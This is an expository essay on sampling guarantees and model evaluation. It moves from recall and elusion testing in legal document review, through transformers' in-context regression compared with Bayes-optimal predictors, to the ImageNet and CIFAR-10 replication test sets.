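Lawyers draw documents without replacement so that they don't label the same email twice. Hoeffding proved in 1963 that his inequality still holds for such samples. The expected value of a convex function of the total is never larger without replacement than with it, and the exponential function used to prove the inequality is convex.

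To get 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / (2n)).

With n = 2,399, ε is 0.028, so the measured error rate of one fixed model is within about 2.8 percentage points of its true error rate on the pool. This holds whether the model is a neural network, a keyword search or a coin toss.

The model has to be fixed before the sample is drawn. MSL's lawyers used their first random sample for training, so the trained model's score on that sample has no such guarantee. They could still use the sample to estimate how many relevant emails the pool contained, because that estimate doesn't involve a model.

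### Choosing among many models

Now suppose the lawyers have 1,000 candidate models and keep the one with the fewest errors on the sample. The winner may have been lucky. To allow for this, we ask how likely it is that *any* of the M candidates has a misleading score. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities, so

Pr(some f in H has |R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2M · exp(−2nε²).

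At 95% confidence, ε = √(ln(2M/0.05) / (2n)). For M = 1,000 models and n = 2,399 documents, ε is 4.7 percentage points. For a million models it is only 6.0 points, because the formula uses the logarithm of M.

This leads to a guarantee for empirical risk minimisation, the method of picking the model f̂ with the lowest empirical risk. Let f_H be the model in the class with the lowest population risk. If every score is within ε of the truth, then

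R(f̂) ≤ R̂(f̂) + ε ≤ R̂(f_H) + ε ≤ R(f_H) + 2ε.

The middle step holds because f̂ did at least as well as f_H on the sample. The estimation error, R(f̂) − R_H, is therefore at most 2ε, or 9.4 points for 1,000 models. MIT's *Introduction to Supervised Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization* (2023) describes the same pattern for finite classes, where estimation error grows with the logarithm of the class size and shrinks as the training set grows.

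The bound is a worst case, and the lawyers can get a smaller margin by testing the winner on a fresh random sample. The winner is then one model, fixed before the sample is drawn, so the margin is 2.8 points again, as long as they don't keep using that sample to choose between models.

Counting models doesn't work when the class is infinite, and even the class of all thresholds on a relevance score is infinite. Seldin notes that the richness of the class matters more than the number of rules, because similar rules tend to do well by chance on the same data. Vapnik and Chervonenkis made this precise by counting the different ways a class can label n given documents. Thresholds can label n documents with different scores in only n + 1 ways, one for each place the cut can fall. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set of documents that the class can label in every possible way. For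 thresholds it is 1, because no threshold can accept the lower-scoring of two documents and reject the higher. When n is at least d, a class can produce at most (en/d)^d labellings of n documents, where e is about 2.718. The bound then has a term close to d · ln(n/d) in place of ln M, with worse constants. Its proof introduces an imaginary second sample and swaps cases between the two, so it relies directly on exchangeability.

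A linear model with a weight for each of 10,000 words, plus a constant, has a VC dimension of 10,001. This exceeds 2,399, so the VC bound gives no guarantee for a model trained on the sample. The model may well be good, but the lawyers need a fresh sample to find out.

### When few documents are relevant

Estimating the error rate to within 2.8 points is not enough when few documents are relevant. If only 1% of the pool is relevant, or 30,000 emails out of three million, a model that rejects every email is 99% accurate but finds none of the relevant ones. Courts therefore look at recall, which Peck defines as the fraction of relevant documents that the review identifies, and precision, the fraction of identified documents that are relevant.

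A random sample of 2,399 emails contains only about 24 relevant ones. If the model finds 18 of them, its estimated recall is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 53% to 90%. The other 2,375 emails help measure accuracy and precision but not recall. To measure recall to within five percentage points, whatever its value, the lawyers would need about 385 relevant emails in the sample, so they would have to read about 38,000 random emails.

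Sampling only the rejected documents is a popular shortcut. If a share p of them is relevant, the chance of finding none in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p is larger than about 3/n. So if n draws turn up no relevant documents, one can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 is −ln(0.05) ≈ 2.996, rounded.

If MSL's lawyers found no relevant emails in their second sample of 2,399, the rate among the rejected documents would be below about 0.125%. That would still allow almost 3,700 relevant documents among the 2.95 million rejected. A sample of this size could easily miss a few decisive emails, and the same is true of any failure too rare to show up in a sample.

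The plaintiffs complained that the protocol set no limit on how many relevant documents the final sample could contain. Peck thought it was too early to set one. He wrote that a single "hot" document might require retraining the software, while several that added nothing to the case might not matter. In the terms used earlier, these mistakes have very different losses, but a count weights them equally.

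Checking the rejected documents is still much better than trusting the searchers' impressions. Peck describes a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron in which experienced legal searchers searched 40,000 documents about a train accident. They believed they had met their target of finding at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20%.

### Which documents to sample

By 2025 and 2026, lawyers were mostly arguing about where validation samples should come from. In many reviews, software continually chooses the documents most likely to be relevant, people label them, and the model updates. The team stops when few relevant documents are turning up. Lawyers call the unread documents the null set, and the elusion rate is the share of them that are relevant.

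Many teams sample only the null set. They take the number of documents that reviewers marked relevant and divide it by that number plus the estimated number of relevant documents left unread. This assumes that the reviewers made no mistakes. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by an association of e-discovery specialists, gives a hypothetical pool of five million documents to show what can go wrong:

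| Group | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant by reviewers | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Marked irrelevant by reviewers | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

Estimated recall is 76% (250,000 / 330,000) using only the sample of unread documents, and 37% (225,000 / 605,000) using all three samples. The lawyers sample the groups at different rates, but they draw at random within each group, so each sampled document can represent a known number of documents in its group (500, 1,500 or 2,000).

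The reviewers in this example are unusually bad. Its author, Douglas Forrest, also advises plaintiffs' lawyers, who benefit from stricter checks. But the same problem occurs in real reviews. ACEDS cites a 2024 comparison, based on 169,000 documents from a real case, in which the shortcut overstated recall by 16 to 36 points in five instances. One of the researchers, Maura Grossman, had earlier designed the three-group procedure for a court, so she also had a stake in the result.

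A June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave gives a starker example. According to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, the firm reviewed 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid company Mallinckrodt twice, once with a generative AI tool and once with an active-learning model and 24 reviewers. The AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents and the human-led review found 64%. Yet the human-led review's software reported a recall of 100%, because a sample of the unread documents contained no relevant ones. As ACEDS explains, the reviewers had read the missed relevant documents and wrongly marked them irrelevant, so the software's sample excluded them. The 64% came from an expert who read a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how either review had classified each document.

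The blind expert guards against reviewer error, which random sampling cannot fix. Peck cites research in which human reviewers agreed with one another only about 70–75% of the time. If the person checking a sample repeats the original reviewers' mistakes, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

In April 2025, in the Insulin Pricing litigation, Judge Singh ordered the drug benefits company Express Scripts to sample the full set of documents, including those that people had already reviewed. Express Scripts had wanted to exclude documents that went through its quality control. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute* (2025) reports that she also declined to set a stopping point in advance, much as Peck had thirteen years earlier.

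Other courts have demanded less. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, describe *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a 2026 antitrust case in which a generative AI tool made the final decisions about relevance. LinkedIn used no training set of labelled documents, and people checked samples of the tool's output. The court denied the plaintiffs' request for LinkedIn's elusion estimates and error rate because the plaintiffs had identified no specific deficiency in what LinkedIn produced. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) still considers elusion, precision and recall important parts of a defensible review.

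A carefully labeled random sample of the pool measures such a tool as well as it measures a model that the lawyers trained themselves, but it measures performance only on that pool. LinkedIn first used 25 search strings to remove documents, then gave the tool the remaining 204,000 or so. A sample of those can't reveal relevant documents that the search strings missed. In an example from ACEDS, the search terms catch 50% of relevant documents and the model finds 70% of those, so overall recall is 35%.

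### Measuring a model and learning one

Random sampling lets the lawyers measure any model without assumptions about the documents. Two results, which at first seem to contradict each other, show how far random sampling also lets them learn a good model without such assumptions.

Charles Stone proved in 1977 that some learning methods are universally consistent, meaning that their expected population risk approaches the Bayes risk for any population as IID data accumulate. One example is the k-nearest-neighbour method, which takes a majority vote among the k most similar training cases. For inputs with a fixed number of measurements, the method is universally consistent if k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero, where n is the number of training cases. The single-neighbour method described at the start may end up with twice the Bayes risk, and increasing k in this way removes that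 gap.

No method learns well from a finite sample in every population, a result known as the no-free-lunch theorem. A simple version uses a pool of documents with no duplicates, of which 2,399 have labels. Every possible labelling of the rest has a mirror image in which each of those documents gets the opposite label. If a method is wrong on 10% of the unlabelled documents under one labelling, it is wrong on 90% under the mirror image. Every method, including one that ignores its training data, therefore has an average error rate of exactly 50% on the unlabelled documents across all possible labellings.

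Stone's theorem and the no-free-lunch theorem can both be true because they fix the population and the sample size in different orders. Stone's theorem fixes the population first, then lets the sample grow as large as necessary. The required size depends on the population, so the theorem gives no sample size that is enough for all populations. The no-free-lunch theorem fixes the sample size first, and there is then a population on which the method fails at that size.

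The average over all labellings treats relevance as if a separate coin toss decided it for each email, but real relevance has a pattern. An email that mentions a plaintiff's name and the word "promotion" is more likely to matter in a discrimination case than a newsletter, and other emails with similar words probably matter too. A model that learns from words relies on this pattern. Empirical risk minimisation also relies on it, although less visibly, because its guarantee limits only the estimation error and does not reduce the approximation error.

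If a coin toss decided whether each document was relevant, the model's error rate would be near 50%, and a fresh random sample would still estimate it to within 2.8 points. IID sampling is enough to measure how well a model works, but learning a good model from finite data also requires a suitable assumption about the function to be learned.

David Wolpert, who proved several of the no-free-lunch theorems, separates two kinds of error that this argument could confuse. IID error is the usual population risk, where a new case may have the same input as a training case. Off-training-set error counts only inputs that did not occur in training. If m is the probability that a new case has an input already seen in training, then

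R(f) = m · R_seen(f) + (1 − m) · R_new(f),

where R_seen and R_new are the error rates on seen and new inputs.

Suppose 60% of a pool is equal numbers of copies of 100 form letters, and the rest are unique emails. A model memorises its 2,399 training documents and guesses at random on anything else. The sample almost certainly includes every form letter, so the model sorts all the copies correctly. Its IID error is about 0.4 × 50%, or 20%, and its off-training-set error is 50%. The 20% figure is the relevant one for lawyers who only need to sort this pool, and the 50% figure for someone who wants to reuse the model on documents with different texts. When every document is different and the sample is a tiny part of the pool, m is close to zero and the two errors almost coincide.

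### What breaks the symmetry

Lawyers have a good reason to pick training documents by hand, because when 1% of emails are relevant, a random sample of 2,399 contains only about two dozen relevant ones. MSL's lawyers ran searches such as "promotion and Da Silva Moore" and labelled the top fifty hits from each. This gave the model more relevant examples, but these documents are not exchangeable with the rest of the pool.

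Hand-picking test documents can badly distort the measured error rate. If a model is wrong on 10% of the three million documents and the lawyers slightly favour documents it labels correctly (ρ = −0.005 in Meng's formula), the error rate in a sample of 2,399 would be about 4.7%. Hand-picking may do little harm in training if the lawyers choose by the text alone, because the result is covariate shift, where the right label for a given text stays the same. A separate random sample can show whether the trained model works on the whole pool.

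Near-duplicates in the pool don't break the symmetry by themselves, because the shuffle treats a copy like any other document. The problem arises when related documents are drawn together. Suppose the lawyers draw 240 email threads at random and label all ten messages in each. They have 2,400 labelled emails but only 240 random draws. If every thread in the pool has ten messages, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the 240 thread error rates, and the margin widens from 2.8 to 8.8 points. The uncertainty could be that large in practice if the classifier tends to get the messages in a thread all right or all wrong.

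Documents that arrive after the draw could not have been in the sample, so the shuffle guarantees nothing about them. ACEDS lists the addition of dissimilar documents as one source of error in current reviews. In *Da Silva Moore*, the first phase covered about thirty people's emails, and Peck left some shared folders and other sources for later. He also left out the emails of seven male colleagues, whom the plaintiffs wanted to use for comparison, because they would require such a different search. A model might have worked on those emails too, but nobody could have inferred this from a sample that excluded them.

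The labels can also change after the draw. MSL's lawyers had already reviewed their 2,399 emails when the parties agreed to add two topics, one of them complaints to human resources. The emails were still a random sample, but their labels covered only the earlier topics, so the parties let the plaintiffs label the same emails for the new ones. When new emails arrive, the lawyers need a new draw. They can take a random sample from each batch and weight the results by batch size.

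## Transformers on synthetic regression: a trained network beside the exact optimum

The lawyers could measure their model's error but not its excess risk, because nobody knew the Bayes risk of the pool. With synthetic data, researchers define the population themselves, so they can compute the optimum and compare a trained neural network with it.

A well-known experiment of this kind studies in-context learning, in which a trained model picks up a task from a few examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to do linear regression this way. Each task is a list w of eight coefficients. An input x is a list of eight numbers, each from a standard normal distribution, and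 the answer is

y = w · x + ε,

where ε is random noise with mean 0 and variance σ² = 0.25. The network reads a sequence of up to 16 input-answer pairs from one task and predicts each answer from the pairs before it. The loss is squared error.

Raventós and colleagues first drew M tasks, taking every coefficient from a standard normal distribution. For each training sequence they picked one of the M tasks at random and generated fresh inputs and noise, so the same tasks recurred in new sequences. They varied M up to 2²⁰, about a million. Their base model had 8 layers and trained on 128 million sequences, or two million per task when M is 64.

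### Two populations and two optimal predictors

Every sequence in the training population comes from one of the M tasks, while each sequence in the intended population comes from a new task with normally distributed coefficients.

Under squared loss, the best prediction is the conditional mean, as in the height example. The noise has mean zero, so this mean is ŵ · x, where ŵ is the average of w given the pairs seen so far. That average depends on which tasks could have produced those pairs, so the two populations have different optimal predictors.

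In the training population there are only M candidates, w₁ to w_M. Bayes' rule weights each one by how well it fits:

ŵ = Σ pᵢ · wᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²),

where Eᵢ is the sum of task i's squared errors on the pairs seen so far. We can call this the posterior average.

In the intended population, any w is possible. Its probability density given the pairs is proportional to

exp(−|w|² / 2) · exp(−E(w) / 2σ²),

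where the first factor comes from the normal distribution of tasks and the second from the fit. As a function of w this is a bell curve, so its mean is at its peak, where E(w) + σ²|w|² is smallest. Minimising that sum is ridge regression, or least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. The solution is

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X holds the inputs seen so far, one per row, y holds their answers and I is the identity matrix.

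A case with one coefficient shows how the posterior average and ridge regression differ. Suppose the training tasks are two lines through the origin, with slopes 1 and −1, and the first pair is x = 1, y = 0.5. The posterior average estimates a slope of 0.96, because the pair fits slope 1 much better than slope −1. Ridge regression estimates 0.40. If the true slope is 0.5, ridge regression gets closer to it with more pairs, while the posterior average settles on 1. But if the true slope is 1 and the first pair is x = 1, y = 1, the posterior average already estimates 0.999, while ridge regression estimates 0.80.

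### Which predictor the network matches

The network approached the posterior average when trained on few tasks, but ended up close to ridge regression when trained on many. The second result is unexpected, because training minimises loss on the training population, which should lead the network towards the posterior average for any number of tasks M.

| Training tasks | Base model on new tasks | Effect of more sequences per task |
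|---|---|---|
| Up to about 64 | Poor, like the posterior average | Closer to the posterior average |
| About 64 to 16,384 | Better than the posterior average, approaching ridge | Closer to the posterior average |
| 32,768 or more | About as good as ridge | Closer to ridge |

Raventós and colleagues found that the effect of more training data reverses at a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). For a smaller model with 4 layers, the threshold was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² (2,048 and 4,096).

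Above the threshold, the network is not Bayes optimal for the population it trained on, since the posterior average would have a lower loss on that population. The network does well on new tasks because it deviates from that optimum.

A rough calculation shows that the network can't be doing this by looking up a similar training task. For a new task of typical size, always predicting zero adds about 8 to the expected squared error, on top of the noise. Using the closest of 64 training tasks adds about 4, and using the closest of 32,768 adds about 0.8. Ordinary least squares on 15 pairs adds 0.33, and ridge regression does at least as well on average. Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the network just stores its training tasks imprecisely. They spread each training task into a small cloud of nearby tasks and chose the amount of spread that worked best on new tasks. From 2¹³ training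 tasks upwards, the network still did better than the predictor based on these clouds.

The number of tasks required also grew slowly with the size of the problem. The threshold was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks for 8, 16 and 32 coefficients, although the volume of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of coefficients. Replacing the normal distribution of tasks with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, gave a threshold in the same range.

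### Sampling tasks and sampling examples

Suppose a developer trains a network on 64 tasks and tests it on new sequences from the same 64. The test sequences are IID draws from the training population, and the network scores close to the Bayes risk. The score is a fair estimate of how the network will perform on those 64 tasks, but it is badly misleading for someone who wants a general regression tool.

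Each training sequence, taken alone, has the same distribution as a sequence from the intended population, with normally distributed task coefficients and random inputs and noise. But like messages in the same email thread, the sequences are not all independent, because two million of them share each task. The relevant sample size for new tasks is therefore 64, the number of separately drawn tasks, rather than 128 million.

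Training on more sequences from the same tasks does not fix this. When Raventós and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the training data below the threshold, the base model moved closer to the posterior average. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a simplified model. With 10 training tasks, loss on those tasks falls throughout training while loss on new tasks rises, whereas with 100 tasks both fall.

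Spreading the same amount of data over more tasks helps with new tasks. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) kept the number of training sequences at 1.2 million while raising the number of tasks from 24 to 192, and the gap in performance between training tasks and new tasks narrowed. But one of the two kinds of learner in the study became less accurate on its training tasks as it improved on new ones.

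There are therefore two sample sizes, the number of training tasks and the number of examples per input. *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity* (2026) explains that more independent training tasks make it easier to select a good general procedure, but the procedure must still infer a new task from only the pairs in its input. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a bound on how far certain simplified transformers, trained on deliberately perturbed inputs, are from the optimum. The bound goes to zero only if both sample sizes grow.

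The guarantee in the nonparametric paper assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. The regression experiment satisfies this assumption by construction. The assumption is much harder to check for a language model, and Raventós and colleagues note that it isn't clear how to divide a large text corpus into tasks and count them.

### Why the network stops short of its training optimum

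A natural explanation is that ridge regression is simpler. It needs one short formula, whatever the number of tasks, while the posterior average needs a list of all M of them. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turn this into a quantitative model. They treat the network's output as a mixture:

prediction = p · (posterior average) + (1 − p) · (ridge regression).

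The weight p depends on the number of training steps, N:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔC.

Here ΔL is how much lower the posterior average's loss is on the training tasks, and ΔC is a penalty for its extra complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. They fit γ, α and an exponent inside ΔC to the network's predictions.

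Early in training N is small, so the complexity penalty outweighs the loss term and the network behaves like ridge regression. As N grows, the loss term can overtake the penalty, and the network switches to the posterior average. Adding tasks delays this switch because it raises the penalty and makes the two predictors more alike, which shrinks ΔL. The model implies that the delay grows faster than the number of tasks.

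*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies this switch at intermediate numbers of tasks and also explains it as a trade-off between loss and complexity. In such cases a developer could get a better general tool by stopping training early, but would see better results from continuing if they tested only on the training tasks.

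Wurgaft and colleagues tested their formula on regression, classification and guessing the mix of balls in an urn. For regression, it explained on average 97% of the variance in the network's predictions, with three fitted numbers for each group of 11 training runs. That is impressive for such a simple formula, but they fitted and tested it only on sequences from the training tasks. In three classification settings, they also had to multiply one predictor's compressed size, their measure of complexity, by five to get a good fit. Two predictors are not always enough. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses four to describe transformers trained on Markov chains, sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before.

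The two groups disagree about what happens above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues found that the small model kept getting closer to ridge regression there, even when they trained it four times as long, up to two million steps. Wurgaft and colleagues say they have refuted this. In their runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the network got closer to both ridge regression and the posterior average over 100,000 steps, but it approached the posterior average faster. They think it would eventually switch to the posterior average.

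I don't think that refutes Raventós and colleagues, since the distance to ridge regression did fall, as they had claimed. The new runs also used far fewer tasks than the original thresholds, with less noise and longer sequences. We don't yet know whether a large number of tasks prevents the switch or only delays it beyond any training run tried so far. In Wurgaft and colleagues' own formula, the delay can become infinite if the two predictors are similar enough.

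Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more, and Raventós and colleagues found that enlarging their small model raised the threshold. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold but made the network match ridge regression less closely.

Raventós and colleagues called the behaviour above the threshold "non-Bayesian" because it is not optimal for the training population. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that ridge regression is also Bayesian, with the full normal distribution as its prior. The two groups mostly disagree about which population "Bayesian" should refer to.

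### How close trained networks come

The regression experiments compare predictions, but different beliefs about a task can lead to the same prediction. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, therefore try to recover the prior. They let a trained network continue a sequence many times and infer the task each completed sequence seems to describe. The spread of these tasks shows the network's implicit prior when it starts from an empty input, and its posterior when it starts from a non-empty one.

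They first tried this on a network trained on coin tosses, with every bias equally likely. Given 5 ones and 27 zeros, the network's continuations implied a distribution over biases close to the exact posterior. The method also reproduced the task threshold and the temporary period of ridge-like behaviour, so those findings don't depend on comparing predictions alone.

When researchers draw a new task for every training sequence, the training and intended populations are the same, and the network has no fixed list of tasks to memorise. Small transformers can then come very close to the optimum. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal et al., 2025) reports that they matched exact posteriors to within 0.001 bits, while simpler networks of similar capacity did far worse. *Universal priors* (2026) trains transformers to estimate many unknown quantities at once, and their distance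 from the exact Bayesian estimator is small compared with that estimator's own regret.

Harder problems need larger networks. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) generated sequences in which each symbol stands for a pair of hidden states, using a code that changes from one sequence to the next, and computed the optimal predictor under log loss. After 1,024 symbols, two-layer transformers had an excess risk of about 0.1 bits per symbol and had barely used the hidden structure. Eight-layer transformers with more training came within about 0.002 bits of the optimum.

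They then took a transformer trained on sequences with a single fixed code and tested it on a different population, in which the code was scrambled and nothing in the input signaled the change. For one setting, they calculated beforehand that the optimal predictor for the training population would lose 2.237 bits per symbol compared with a predictor given the new source, however long the sequence became. After 1,024 symbols, the optimal predictor was losing 2.299 bits and the transformer 2.309. Only 0.01 bits of the transformer's loss came from its failure to match the training optimum, so a better-trained network would have done almost as badly.

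## A second ImageNet test set: how close a careful copy comes

In the regression experiments, researchers could draw fresh cases from a population they had specified. No one has specified the population behind a set of photographs, so someone who wants more photographs like those in an old test set can usually only repeat the steps that produced it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* for two of the most widely used benchmarks (public datasets for comparing models).

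CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 tiny images in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks, with 10,000 set aside for testing. ImageNet has a thousand classes and much larger photographs. By 2019 researchers had competed on both for almost ten years, and many had tuned their models on the test images.

### Repeating the recipe

The CIFAR-10 images came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that search engines had returned for about 75,000 keywords. Recht and colleagues found the keyword behind each CIFAR-10 image and collected new images in nearly the same proportions. The proportions matter because the most common keyword for "airplane" is "stealth bomber", and a stealth bomber looks little like a passenger jet. One researcher selected images using the same written instructions as the students who had picked the originals, and another checked the selections, as the original researchers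 had done. The team removed near-duplicates, kept 2,000 images and ran no models on them during collection.

For ImageNet, the researchers searched Flickr, a photo site, for photos uploaded at about the same time as the originals. Like the original team, they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to look at grids of 48 photos and select those showing a given object. At least ten workers saw each photo, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also included original ImageNet photos, so that their selection frequencies could be measured too. The researchers then chose ten new photos per class, 10,000 in total, to match the frequencies of the originals.

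Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. These are some of the models:

| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG network | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
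| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

The ranking hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first, and the best ImageNet model fell only to third. In percentages, straight lines fit the scores well:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy ≈ 1.69 · old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy ≈ 1.11 · old accuracy − 20.2.

A model that was one point better on the old CIFAR-10 test was therefore about 1.7 points better on the new one.

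### Chance, test reuse or a changed population

Let P be the population behind the old test set and P′ the population behind the new one. If R̂ and R̂′ are a model's error rates on the two test sets, the increase in error splits into three parts:

R̂′(f) − R̂(f) = [R_P(f) − R̂(f)] + [R_P′(f) − R_P(f)] + [R̂′(f) − R_P′(f)].

The first bracket is how much the old test set overstated the model's performance, perhaps because developers had tuned the model on those images. The second is the effect of changing the population, and the third is the random error from drawing the new test set.

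Sampling error is far too small to explain the drops. With 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval for a model's accuracy is at most about one point either way, and the 99.99% interval is at most two. Hoeffding's inequality, which is more conservative, gives a 95% margin of 1.4 points. For the 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images, the 95% interval is about 1.3 points either way at 90% accuracy.

Test reuse is a more serious possible explanation. As Blum and Hardt explain in *The Ladder* (2015), much of the usual theory fails when people choose their next model after seeing how earlier ones scored. The earlier bound for choosing among many models assumes that all the candidates were fixed before anyone looked at the test set.

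To see how much this matters, suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions and a contestant submits 401 sets of random answers. Whenever a set scores below 50%, the contestant reverses all its answers. The contestant then submits the majority vote of the 401 sets. After the reversals, each set is right only about 50.4% of the time, but the majority vote scores about 56%. On new questions it would score 50%. For a similar number of models fixed in advance, the earlier bound allows an error of only about 2.2 points.

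### Why the slopes count against overfitting

If developers had overfitted to the old test sets, later models would probably have benefited most, since they came from more rounds of tuning. Part of each improvement would then disappear on new images, and a line fitted to accuracy on the new test set against accuracy on the old one would have a slope below 1. Recht and colleagues found slopes above 1, with 95% confidence intervals of 1.63 to 1.76 for CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 for ImageNet.

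However, harder images can produce a slope above 1 by themselves, because a model with 98% accuracy has few borderline successes to lose. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier has a skill s. The classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. If difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², then

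accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

If every image gets harder by the same amount, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls by the same amount for every classifier. The CIFAR-10 results fit this well. The fall is between 0.42 and 0.47 for all seven models that Recht and colleagues highlight, whose original accuracies range from 85.6% to 98.4%. If the better models had overfit more, their fall should have been larger, but there is no such trend.

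For eight ImageNet models the fall is between 0.31 and 0.36, and it tends to be slightly larger for the better ones. This difference could be a trace of overfitting, or the new photos could vary more in difficulty. Recht and colleagues don't claim that their model is the true explanation, and they point out that the slopes can't rule out overfitting that affects every model about equally.

Kaggle competitions provide a cleaner test. Contestants see their scores on one part of the test set throughout the competition, and the organisers use another part only once, for the final ranking. If the organisers split the test set at random, both parts come from the same population, so any systematic gap must come from reuse. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared results on the two parts in over a hundred competitions and found little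 evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also reports that public and private scores generally move in parallel, although both vary considerably. Overfitting does happen in individual cases, and Blum and Hardt mention numerous forum posts about inflated public scores.

One reason for this resilience may be that many image models make very similar predictions, whereas the contestant's answers were random. Miller (2022) observes this similarity in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* and proves that it protects against overfitting. When two models make nearly the same mistakes, chance affects their scores almost equally, so picking the higher score gains little from chance. Miller also built a new test set for SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia articles, and found no evidence of overfitting after more than five years of heavy reuse.

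### What changed in the population

Since chance and reuse are unlikely, the most likely explanation is a difference between P and P′. Recht and colleagues showed how easily such a difference could arise when they built two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr photos. They checked the labels in all three sets by hand and changed only how they used the selection frequencies. In their measurements, the original photos had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

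| How they chose the new photos | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the original frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from those with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of photos alone changed average accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks tested, excluding AlexNet and similar models.

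The difference is hard to detect in the images. Recht and colleagues trained networks to tell old CIFAR-10 test images from new ones, and the best was right 53.1% of the time, which is compatible with guessing. Adding half of the new images to the training data raised a VGG network's accuracy on the other half from 84.9% to 85.1% or 85.4%, depending on the split, though about 1,000 extra images may have been too few to help.

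Humans did not find the new images harder either. Nine graduate students labelled the roughly 5% of images in each CIFAR-10 test set that the most models had misclassified. Their average accuracy was 0.8 percentage points higher on the new images. The experiment included only 115 new images, but it suggests that the Bayes risk had not risen much. If so, the models' extra errors were mostly excess risk, which a better model could avoid.

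### How noisy matching made the copy harder

ImageNet accuracy fell by almost 12 points on the new photos, even though they had slightly higher selection frequencies than the old ones. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traces most of the drop to the way the photos were matched on selection frequency. About ten workers judged each photo, so its measured selection frequency was only a rough estimate of the share of all workers who would select it.

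Suppose there are only two kinds of photo. A worker selects a clear photo with probability 0.9 and a doubtful one with probability 0.6. In the old test set 80% of photos are clear, because its creators had already filtered them. Among the new candidates from Flickr, only 30% are. Ten workers look at each photo, and eight of them select it. This happens to 19.4% of clear photos and 12.1% of doubtful ones, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the photo is clear is

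old photo: 0.8 · 0.194 / (0.8 · 0.194 + 0.2 · 0.121) ≈ 86.5%

new candidate: 0.3 · 0.194 / (0.3 · 0.194 + 0.7 · 0.121) ≈ 40.7%.

Two photos that both score eight out of ten are therefore not equally likely to be clear. Matching the whole distribution of scores gives a new test set in which only 61% of photos are clear. If a model is right on 90% of clear photos and 50% of doubtful ones, its accuracy falls from 82% on the original test set to 74% on the new one.

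The problem can't be seen in the scores used for matching, because the matching makes their average 84% in both sets. If a fresh group of workers scored the photos, the average would stay at 84% for the old photos but fall to about 78% for the new ones.

Engstrom and colleagues found the same pattern when they had 40 new workers judge each photo. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old photos and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Both figures may have risen because Engstrom and colleagues paid more and required workers to have good records. This should not affect the comparison much, because the workers saw old and new photos side by side without knowing which were which.

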